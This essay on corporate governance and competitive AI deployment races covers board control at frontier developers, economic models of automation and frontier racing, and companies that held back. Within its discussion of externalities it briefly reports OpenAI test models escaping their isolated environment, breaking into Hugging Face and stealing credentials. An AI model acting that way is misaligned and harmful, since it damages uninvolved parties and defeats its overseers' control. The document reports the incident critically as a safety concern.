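# Corporate governance and competitive races to deploy AI

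## Who decides how fast a company deploys AI

Corporate governance is the set of rules, offices and incentives that determine who makes a company's decisions and whom those people answer to. It includes directors' legal duties, shareholders' votes, executives' pay and the purposes founders write into a company's charter. Most of it developed because the people who run a large company are usually spending other people's money. AI adds the newer problem that a company's technology may turn dangerous, and OpenAI and Anthropic have set up a foundation, a trust and special shares partly so that somebody can slow the company down if that happens. It is much less clear whether ordinary boards could show similar restraint by releasing, scaling or automating later or less than short-term profit would favour.

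### Two races

Competition makes restraint hard. In a deployment race, each firm speeds up because its rivals do, though all of them might be better off if they all went slower. AI has two such races, which cause different kinds of harm.

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models, are racing to release them. A developer that falls behind risks losing customers, researchers and the money for its next model. After reading the documents for Anthropic's share sale, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concluded that Anthropic will not do much "pacing" on its own. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. On his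 reading, Anthropic will host outside evaluators but wants other pacing measures to apply across the industry.

The race to release AI is a problem mainly because companies share the danger with everyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and stole internal credentials. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, yet it bore some of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning that it falls on others and so the firm does not count it when making decisions. Future harms could be far larger than a break-in. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential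 risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). This danger depends heavily on the least careful developer, because if one company waits and another releases an equally dangerous model, the public is hardly any safer.

The automation race is between ordinary firms, such as insurers, banks and retailers, that can replace labour with AI and then undercut competitors that have not. Even if the AI works as intended, this race could do damage by reducing employment and demand. An insurer that dismisses a thousand claims handlers keeps all the savings in wages, but those people spent their wages at hundreds of other businesses, which bear most of the lost sales. If enough firms do the same, sales could drop across the economy even though every firm made a sensible decision. How likely that is depends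 on whether the displaced workers find other jobs and on who spends the savings.

One company's restraint therefore has different effects in the two races. An insurer that keeps its claims handlers preserves those jobs, at least for as long as it can survive against cheaper competitors, but a developer that holds back a dangerous model may achieve very little if a rival launches a similar one the next month. The races are also connected, since frontier developers sell the tools that ordinary firms use to automate, and a later release delays the automation that the new model would have made possible.

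### The parts of a company

Shareholders own the company. Each share normally carries a claim on profits and a vote to elect the board of directors, a small group with final authority over the business. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the company day to day and hires everyone else. The company's founding document, its charter, sets its purpose and the powers attached to each kind of share. Changing the charter normally requires approval from the board and a shareholder vote. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty.

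Shareholders do not manage the company and cannot ordinarily order the board to release a model or cancel an automation programme. They can replace the directors or pass advisory resolutions, which the directors may ignore. At an insurer, an automation programme typically starts with the chief executive and the heads of the divisions concerned, and reaches the board as part of a budget or restructuring plan. Shareholders learn of it from the results. Ordinary firms also have no equivalent of the safety teams at frontier developers, whose job includes arguing for delay.

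Votes need not match ownership. Suppose a founder keeps 10 shares that carry ten votes each, and the public buys 90 shares that carry one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. Stock exchanges call this a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had multiple share classes, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

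A charter can separate control from ownership even further. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company when it reorganised in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Yet the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors.

### A six-month delay, from the safety team to the investors

Suppose a developer has finished a model and plans to launch it next month. In testing, the safety team finds that the model can discover and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. The team recommends a six-month delay so that software makers can fix the flaws and the team can build better safeguards.

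The safety team knows the most about the danger but usually has little power over the decision to deploy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and executives then decide whether to deploy the model. They can overrule the group's recommendation without anyone outside the company noticing. The safety team can then only appeal to the board, alert a regulator, or resign.

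A chief executive asked to delay a model's launch by six months can agree, cut the delay to six weeks, release the model to a few trusted customers or launch on schedule. The downsides of waiting are immediate and easy to count: missed revenue, annoyed customers and a rival's launch in the meantime. The benefit is avoiding an accident that might never have happened anyway. Chief executives presumably decide on some delays that the public never hears about.

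The board can overrule the chief executive to speed up or slow down deployment, and can dismiss a chief executive who will not comply. But directors are mostly part-time and depend on management for their information, so they cannot delay a model over a test result they have not been shown. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the Hugging Face attack. *Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether the directors responsible for safety had heard about the earlier containment failures, and found no public evidence that those directors had any dedicated staff.

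Dismissing a chief executive is also harder than a board's formal powers suggest. OpenAI's board had the power to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. Employees have no formal role in such decisions, but an AI developer is worth little without its researchers, and the staff often own shares whose value depends on growth.

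OpenAI now has an additional check on releases, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under the Delaware attorney general's terms, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. In an ordinary company, anyone senior enough to delay a launch can also order one, but the committee has no power to force a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a May 2026 trial that it had formally requested delays twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is evidence that a body above management can slow a frontier developer, but it is limited because outsiders don't know which models he meant or whether the delays lasted days or months.

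Anthropic's arrangement is less direct. An independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, but its special shares carry no general voting rights, so the trustees can delay a deployment mainly through the directors they choose.

Investors are the last group with a say in how fast a company deploys AI. In a listed company with widely spread ownership, they can sell their shares, complain in public and vote against the directors at the next annual meeting. That meeting may be many months away, and a six-month delay in deployment could be over by then. Investors influence the decision mostly in advance, because directors who expect trouble may never approve the delay. A majority shareholder can act much faster, often without waiting for the annual meeting. In an unlisted company, investors can also refuse to fund the next model.

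Special structures also change this last step. Anthropic states in its share-sale documents that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. At OpenAI, only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it is not alone in being able to remove them, as Not For Private Gain pointed out after the reorganisation. A director who backed an unpopular delay could therefore be removed without the Foundation's agreement, although only the Foundation could name the successor.

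Nobody in this chain, from the safety team to the largest investor, can stop a rival from launching in the second month.

### Permission, motive and obligation

Corporate governance tools differ in how they affect the person deciding on a deployment delay, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion.

Some governance arrangements widen directors' latitude, the range of decisions they can make without losing a lawsuit or their seats. A founder's voting majority largely removes the risk of losing seats, whichever pace the founder chooses. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, need not fear that other shareholders will vote him out for holding a model back for six months or for rushing it out. The public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its charter, also widens latitude. Owners can take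 this latitude away. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI continued to claim the status in court for a year afterwards.

Being allowed to decide how fast to deploy AI is different from having a reason to move quickly or slowly. Pay tied to the share price may give an executive a reason to launch early, while fear of liability gives a reason to wait. Anthropic seems to have had this distinction in mind in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it described its aim as giving directors the "accountability and incentives" to balance profit against public benefit. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which removes one reason to hurry but doesn't necessarily give them a reason to wait. A trustee could sincerely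 believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, and therefore want to release a model soon.

An obligation binds people who would rather not comply, provided that somebody can enforce it. Under the 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security matters. This is stricter than permission, but it restricts only the reasons directors may weigh, so a director who thinks the safeguards adequate can still vote to launch. A halt ordered by the safety committee is closer to a true obligation because management has to obey it, but the committee's members must first be willing to order it. The obligation's scope is also in some doubt, since OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security matter.

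Permitting a board to delay deploying AI will probably achieve little by itself in a race, because a board that loses customers by waiting will usually choose not to wait. A well-meaning director who has a motive to delay but no permission risks being removed. Corporate governance rarely requires a company to keep human workers, so almost all the measures available in the automation race give boards only permission or a motive to wait.

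### Who controls the main developers

OpenAI has not listed its shares, though it announced a confidential IPO filing with the US securities regulator on June 8, 2026 (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026 and said the company had to deal with safety and alignment, among other things, first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the IPO window had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Anthropic began trading on November 19 after raising a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and the owner of xAI (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

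The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Company | Legal form | Listed? | Who holds voting control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | No | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Yes, since November 2026 | Split: the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board |
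| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Ordinary for-profit company | Yes | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, jointly |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Ordinary for-profit company | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk, founder and chief executive |
| Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit company | Yes | Nobody; each share has one vote and ownership is widely spread |

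Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a controlled company because of the co-founders' single special share, which carries no claim on profits. That share does not elect the trust's directors, so neither the founders nor the trustees hold all the power. Mowshowitz thinks the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support if the two disagreed over a release.

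Of the six companies, only Microsoft resembles the textbook case in which scattered shareholders can together replace the board. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive who would decide on the six-month delay also holds the votes that could reverse that decision, so the chain from safety team to investors depends largely on one person's judgment. Outside investors who want a slower release race have little effective voting power at most of these companies. They have more at the ordinary listed firms in the automation race, where shares usually still carry one vote each.

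## Why holding back alone does not pay: the economic models

Economists have built formal models of both AI races, and in most of them a company that holds back alone loses money without changing the outcome much. The models are small, usually with a few identical firms making one or two decisions each. Their calibrations are illustrative, so none of the percentages below is an estimate of how many jobs will be lost or how likely a catastrophe is. The models are useful because they separate the forces that push a company to hurry, which makes it easier to ask which of them a board, a pay contract or a charter could change.

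### Five insurers and their customers' wages

The clearest model of the automation race comes from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Picture five identical insurers whose employees do all the work at first. Each insurer chooses an automation rate, *a*, which is the share of its tasks that it hands over to AI. Its choice affects its profit in three ways:

- It saves *s* on every automated task, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI.
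- It pays integration costs, which climb as it moves from easy tasks to hard ones. The friction *k* sets how steeply they climb.
- It loses sales, because dismissed workers spend less. *L* is the demand the whole sector loses for each automated task.

The insurers share the market equally, so each one's sales depend on *A*, the average automation rate across all five. Per unit of workforce, an insurer's profit above what it would earn if nobody automated is:

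s·a − L·A − (k/2)·a²

The trouble comes from the middle term. When one insurer automates another task, the sector loses *L* in demand, but that insurer loses only a fifth of it. Its four rivals lose the rest. With *N* firms, each keeps automating until the saving on the next task no longer covers its own share of the lost sales plus the integration cost, which happens at:

a = (s − L/N)/k

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and stop earlier, at:

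a = (s − L)/k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with an AI that does a task for 30% of the wage, so with a wage of 1, *s* is 0.70. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, so *L* is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. With five insurers and *k* set to 1, each insurer automates 63% of its tasks, although all five would earn more if each automated 35%. The profits below are fractions of an insurer's original wage bill.

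| Situation | Automation rates | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five hold back | 0.35 each | 0.061 each |
| Nobody holds back | 0.63 each | 0.022 each |
| One holds back alone | 0.35 for that firm, 0.63 for the rest | −0.017 for that firm, 0.042 for each rival |
| One defects alone | 0.63 for that firm, 0.35 for the rest | 0.100 for that firm, 0.042 for each rival |

The insurer that holds back alone ends up worse off than if AI had never arrived. Holding back costs it about 3.9% of its wage bill and gives each of its four rivals about 2%, so most of the benefit goes to its competitors. A firm that defects from a general slowdown gains the same 3.9%. Automating 63% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so all five would still automate too much even if their boards foresaw the outcome and agreed with the paper.

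The gap between the competitive automation rate and the jointly best rate widens as the number of firms grows. A monopolist, with no rivals to bear part of the loss, would choose the jointly best rate of 35%. Two firms would each choose about 53%, and a very large number of firms would each choose 70%. Cheaper AI raises both rates equally. AI that also produces more per task widens the gap, because each firm automates partly to take customers from the others, and those gains cancel out when they all do it.

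### Profit sharing, pacts and a tax

Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the lost spending to the sector, but not much. In the five-insurer example, even giving workers all the profits would lower the automation rate only from 63% to 58%, because they spend half of what they receive on insurance. An insurer would not share its profits voluntarily, because 50 cents of each dollar it shared would return to the sector as sales, and only 10 cents of that would go to the insurer itself.

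Voluntary agreements do not solve the problem, whether insurers make them with workers or with one another. Workers can bargain for severance pay, which makes dismissals more expensive and replaces some lost wages, but most of the damage that an insurer ignores when it automates falls on rival insurers, which have no part in that negotiation. A pact among the insurers would include those rivals, but each member would rather be the one outside it. If four of the five agree to maximise their joint profit, they automate 42% of their tasks and earn 0.044 each, while the fifth still automates 63% and earns 0.081. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily observe one another's automation rates, and that by the time they detect cheating, the dismissals may be hard to reverse.

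Their remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the demand loss that falls on rivals:

tax = L·(1 − 1/N)

In the example, the tax is 0.28 per automated task. It cuts the saving per task from 0.70 to 0.42, which makes 35% automation the best choice for each insurer individually. Whether the insurers would welcome the tax depends on who gets the revenue. If the government returns it to them in equal lump sums, each insurer earns the full 0.061. If the government keeps it, each ends up at −0.037, which is worse than the race. A tax on profits would not reduce automation, because taking the same fraction of profit at every automation rate does not change which rate is most profitable. Universal basic income would not reduce it either, because it adds the same amount to demand however much a firm automates.

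Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that "only" an automation tax can correct the problem, but they compared it with just five other instruments, and a legal cap of 35% would produce the same result in their model. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, cites scholars who think automation taxes may be hard to define, administer and justify. For example, an insurer that buys claims software and stops hiring has automated tasks without dismissing anybody. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority, unlike a rival, can demand payroll and purchasing records. They concede that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

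### Where the lost wages go

The argument depends on *L*. If dismissed claims handlers quickly found work at the same pay, *L* would be zero and the insurers would automate at the right rate. If they found better-paid work, the insurers would automate too slowly, because each would ignore the extra customers it created for the others. If workers recovered 70% of their lost wages instead of 30%, *L* would fall to 0.15 and the gap between the competitive and joint rates would shrink from 28 percentage points to 12.

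Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to earlier waves of layoffs, in which displaced workers had large and lasting earnings losses. They admit that AI has not yet displaced people at the scale or speed that would make the trap visible. The sign of the trap would be falling profits across an industry during mass layoffs, whereas a new technology that cuts costs normally raises profits.

Another assumption is that the insurers' owners spend none of their gains in the sector. The economist Brian Albrecht attacked a similar idea in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a widely read Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs wreck the consumer economy. He wrote that the income workers lose goes to capital owners and is "not a shift into thin air". Owners consume some of it and save the rest, and the savings fund investment such as data centres.

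Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested a narrow version of this objection. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the five insurers would still automate 58% of their tasks. But Albrecht's point is broader, because money that leaves insurance can create demand for electricians and computer chips. The insurers would still be in their trap, but the economy as a whole might lose little.

The model may also overstate the social loss. Each insurer produces the same amount however much it automates, so weaker demand lowers prices. The paper then adds up wages and profits without counting what buyers save. This omission doesn't affect the first result, that firms automate more than is good for them, but it weakens the claim that everybody loses.

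*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which wages, saving and investment all adjust. In its pessimistic scenario, workers retrain badly, few people own the gains and AI makes existing equipment obsolete. Automation cuts household consumption roughly in half, from 1.25 to 0.61 in the model's units. If AI instead helps workers move into skilled jobs, with the level of automation and the other assumptions unchanged, consumption is 1.16.

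In Bayraktar's optimistic scenario, consumption rises by 18% overall but falls by about 17% among low-skilled households with little wealth. A rough diagnostic based on American data places the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios. Bayraktar does not model rivalry between firms, so these results are evidence about how large *L* might be, but not about whether firms ignore it. On this evidence, the trap is a real possibility, but its size is unknown.

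### When keeping the staff can pay

A firm that holds back does not always lose. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) studies local service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm either keeps a full team of specialists working with the AI or lets the AI take over much of the team's work. The team is a fixed cost, while AI is billed by use. Clients pay more for the team's work, so a firm with a full team keeps more of each dollar of sales.

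Suppose a full team costs a firm $100,000 a year more than automating but lets it keep an extra 10 cents of every dollar of sales. If every firm in town keeps its team, local wages might support annual sales of $1.04 million per firm, and each team brings in an extra $104,000. If every firm automates, sales might fall to $960,000 per firm. A team would then bring in only $96,000, so no firm would rebuild one alone. In either case, no firm gains by switching on its own, but every firm earns more when they all keep their teams.

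The two models therefore lead to different policies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model requires a tax for as long as displaced workers' lost wages are not replaced. Banerjee and Wang's requires only a temporary transfer from firms that automated to firms that kept their teams, which costs the public nothing and can stop once the teams are back. Banerjee and Wang also reach a different result on ownership. When local people own the firms, the saved wages stay in town as dividends, but fees to the AI supplier still leave, and under some conditions this widens the range of technologies that can leave the town stuck.

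Expectations can decide whether a town's firms keep their teams or automate, because a firm that expects its neighbours to automate has reason to cut its own team first. As AI gets better at working unaided, human specialists add less to a firm's margin, and past some point automating is the only stable outcome.

Which model fits a company probably depends on whether its customers will pay more for work done by people. A law firm's clients might, but an insurer's customers are unlikely to pay extra for a human to process a routine windscreen claim, so the insurer is closer to the harsher model.

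### A prize and a shared danger

Frontier developers compete in the same market and face the same danger. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented an early formal model of their race. It showed how the value of finishing first can lead developers to skimp on safety. Developers in the model decide only once, so none can respond to what a rival does.

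Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the pace at which three competing developers pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A constant 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Moving faster means reaching each new level of capability with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future profits of all three. If they avoid a catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

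In Gan's model, when each developer decides for itself, it devotes half its computing power to capability research and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Only the 69 months and the 6% are results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would devote the assumed 50% to capability research. The results also depend on computing power doubling every six months whatever the developers do. This growth lets them complete the takeoff even though the common rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research.

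In the model, the three developers acting together would wait one more month if doing so cut their cumulative hazard, the model's running total of risk, by 0.0025, enough to offset the discounted profit they would lose. A developer in a race would wait only for a cut of 0.083, about 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, which triples the required cut to 0.0075. The rest of the increase arises because a month's delay improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize.

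The prize's share of the danger is less clear than this suggests. Gan removed the two forces one at a time and measured how far each removal lowered the probability of catastrophe towards its level under the common rule. The prize's share depends on which force is removed first and on how dangerous full speed is.

| | Full speed carries 75% risk | Full speed carries 25% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
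| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap due to the prize, if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the prize, if the shared hazard goes first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard overvalues every reason to hurry, including the prize, by a factor of three. At the lower risk level, the ignored hazard explains slightly more on average than the prize.

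### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also modelled one developer slowing down alone, to the 0.06% that the common rule would set. Its two rivals slow a little too, from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Most of the improvement comes from the developer no longer creating danger itself. Under Gan's formula, the developer's chance of the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred.

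If a rule shared by all developers could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the risk would fall to 47%, a larger reduction than one developer achieves by almost stopping. Raising all three developers' safety budgets from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk only to 54%, because they respond to the lower danger by racing harder. According to Gan, audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 also leave the reward for speed in place.

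Even the 27% depends on an assumption that favours a developer holding back alone. Gan gives each developer a third of the total danger, so one that stops removes nearly a third of it. This assumption fits accidents inside a company's own systems, such as the break-in to Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, because each careless company adds its own accidents. It fits much less well for a dangerous capability, such as help with building a weapon, because the danger begins as soon as one model has that capability.

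### When profit-seeking developers slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, used that second view of danger and still found cases in which selfish firms hold back. In their model, two developers choose their speed from moment to moment and can respond to each other. Neither cares about harm to anybody else. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, *g*, below a developer's top speed of 1. There is no risk while the more advanced developer stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

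Three quantities then determine the outcome. The first is the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point. The second, α, is how strongly a developer's profit grows with its own capability, and the third, β, is how strongly its rival's capability reduces that profit.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
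- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not, because even against a rival that never slows, a leader gains from a brief spell of safety.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples the hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome is possible. A developer with a small lead over a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make racing the better choice. Both developers would do better if both paced than if they raced. They can sustain this if each paces for as long as the other does and races for ever after a breach.

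Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises to 0.9, the boundaries drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to hold the developers back. Patience can help too, because the worst risks of a race come later. Concern for outsiders would also help, since the developers in the model count only their own lost profits.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If rivals and customers see a model only when its developer deploys it, some months after finishing it internally, the developer could race in secret during those months and build a lead before its rival noticed. The rival would start racing in response, but too late to undo the lead. In most of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside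 the company. Anthropic's willingness to host such evaluators could therefore help rivals trust it, whether or not the evaluators find any faults.

The main weakness of this result is that everyone in the model knows how advanced safety knowledge is. Real developers disagree about that, and one that underestimates the danger will act as if it were in the low-hazard case, where only racing makes sense.

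### Customers who pay for safety

In the frontier models above, developers gain customers by being early, and no customer pays extra for safer AI. Tsoy (2026) makes the opposing case in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. There, an AI provider sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the bad publicity or the fine. The agency will therefore pay for safer behaviour, either by training the AI further itself or by paying the provider a higher fee.

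Competition among the agencies pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. The provider is more likely to spend too little, because it bargains with each agency over fees and collects only part of the value its safety work creates. In some cases, fiercer competition also reduces total safety spending by lowering the agencies' profits.

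This mechanism is a good reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety, and it probably describes much everyday work on reliability. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, and the mechanism works only when the people harmed can make a paying customer suffer for it. Hugging Face was not buying the models that broke into its servers, so OpenAI's fees would not have reflected the damage. A developer might well delay a launch by a month because business customers complain about errors, yet still rush out a model that mainly endangers people who have no dealings with those customers.

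### Which terms a company's rules can change

Most tools of corporate governance change something in these equations, though usually at one company only.

| Governance lever | What it could change | What it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider latitude for directors | Nothing in the profit equation; the board may choose a slower pace than the most profitable one | The cost of doing so |
| Pay that executives can cash in only years later | The discount rate, which is the weight on later profits | The losses that fall on rivals and outsiders |
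| Shares for workers | The firm's own share of *L*, slightly | Most of the demand loss |
| Investors who own all the rivals | The firm's share of *L* and of the common hazard, if managers follow those investors' interests | Harm outside their portfolios |
| A benefit charter or mission trust | The weight on jobs or public safety, and the value placed on winning | Rivals' choices |
| Disclosure of internal capabilities | The time a developer can race unseen | The profit from racing openly |

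Greater patience would change little in two of the models. An insurer whose executives cared about the distant future as much as about this year would still take into account only a fifth of the demand it destroyed. In Gan's calibration, a racing developer requires a hazard reduction of 0.083 to accept a month's delay. Removing its impatience entirely would lower that figure only to 0.075, because the prize accounts for the rest. Pay that vests later could matter more in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where a small change can alter the outcome.

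Changing a company's purpose could have a larger effect. If every developer in Gan's model counted the full hazard of its own research but still wanted the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. If instead the prize made up a quarter of what the developers stood to gain, rather than half, the risk would fall to 49%. A charter might lead a company to count the full hazard, and trustees with no financial stake might care less about the prize, unless they want their own company to lead because they think that would be safer.

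Both figures assume that all three developers change. A charter at one of them would not change its rivals' purposes, the number of competitors or the advantage of a head start. An insurer's charter likewise cannot change the price of AI or how quickly dismissed workers find new jobs. If an insurer's directors valued each retained task at 28% of its wage, the insurer would automate only 35% of its work, just as if it paid the tax, but its profit would be −0.017, the same as that of the firm that holds back alone. Its shareholders would have to accept that result every year.

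Companies are more likely to hold back where restraint pays as long as others join in, as with Banerjee and Wang's law firms and the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh. A board in that position can wait without accepting a permanent loss, but it needs the freedom to do so and good evidence that its rivals are waiting too.

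## What happened to companies that held back

The race models predict that a company holding back alone will lose money or market share. Real cases are only a rough test of this, because nobody knows what the same company would have earned by hurrying. They suggest that the penalty is less consistent than the models predict. Some companies were harmed by their caution, but the harshest penalty came from a government rather than a competitor, and investors' complaints often faded within a year.

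### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

Google showed a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it to the public, partly because a chatbot that made things up could damage a search company's reputation. The first consequence was the loss of staff. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built chatbots at Google and wanted to release one, left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring them back.

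Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company later said it had not wanted to speed up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. By then OpenAI's ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, had become the chatbot most people knew.

Anthropic probably lost consumers by delaying, though nobody can say how many. It was a small company in 2022 and might not have been able to serve millions of people. The public benefit is also hard to see, since the delay postponed the chatbot boom by a few months at most and a competitor then started it anyway.

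Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on February 8, 2023, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, or about $100 billion. The fall followed a hurried announcement, so investors may have been reacting to Google's haste rather than its earlier caution. But Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its search engine the day before the shares fell, and the mistake might have mattered much less if investors had not already feared that Google was behind. One day's change in the share price is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. The shares regained their earlier level within about three months.

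### Mythos and a pause in training

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

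Anthropic limited the release of Mythos and gave up what other customers would have paid for it. Outsiders cannot easily estimate that sum, because a developer short of computing power might have had to ration a large new model anyway. The announcement also advertised how capable Anthropic's models were. Any investor objections to the limited release did not prevent the company's record share sale seven months later.

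After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reports. The pause was a response to an accident rather than a precaution, and its commercial cost is unclear. Pausing training delays future products, so any lost sales would appear months later.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down by itself. A board that expects its company to suffer if it slows down alone will not try, even if that expectation is wrong. The expectation is a forecast, and the industry has little experience of a leading developer slowing down substantially while its rivals carried on.

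### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a developer being punished for restraint, although Anthropic restricted a customer's use of its model rather than delaying a release. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

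Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

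Anthropic stood to lose far more than one contract. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and President Trump announced a government-wide ban. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It made that claim while suing over the designation, so it had an incentive to choose a high figure, but losing even a small share of the contractors' spending would exceed the value of the original contract.

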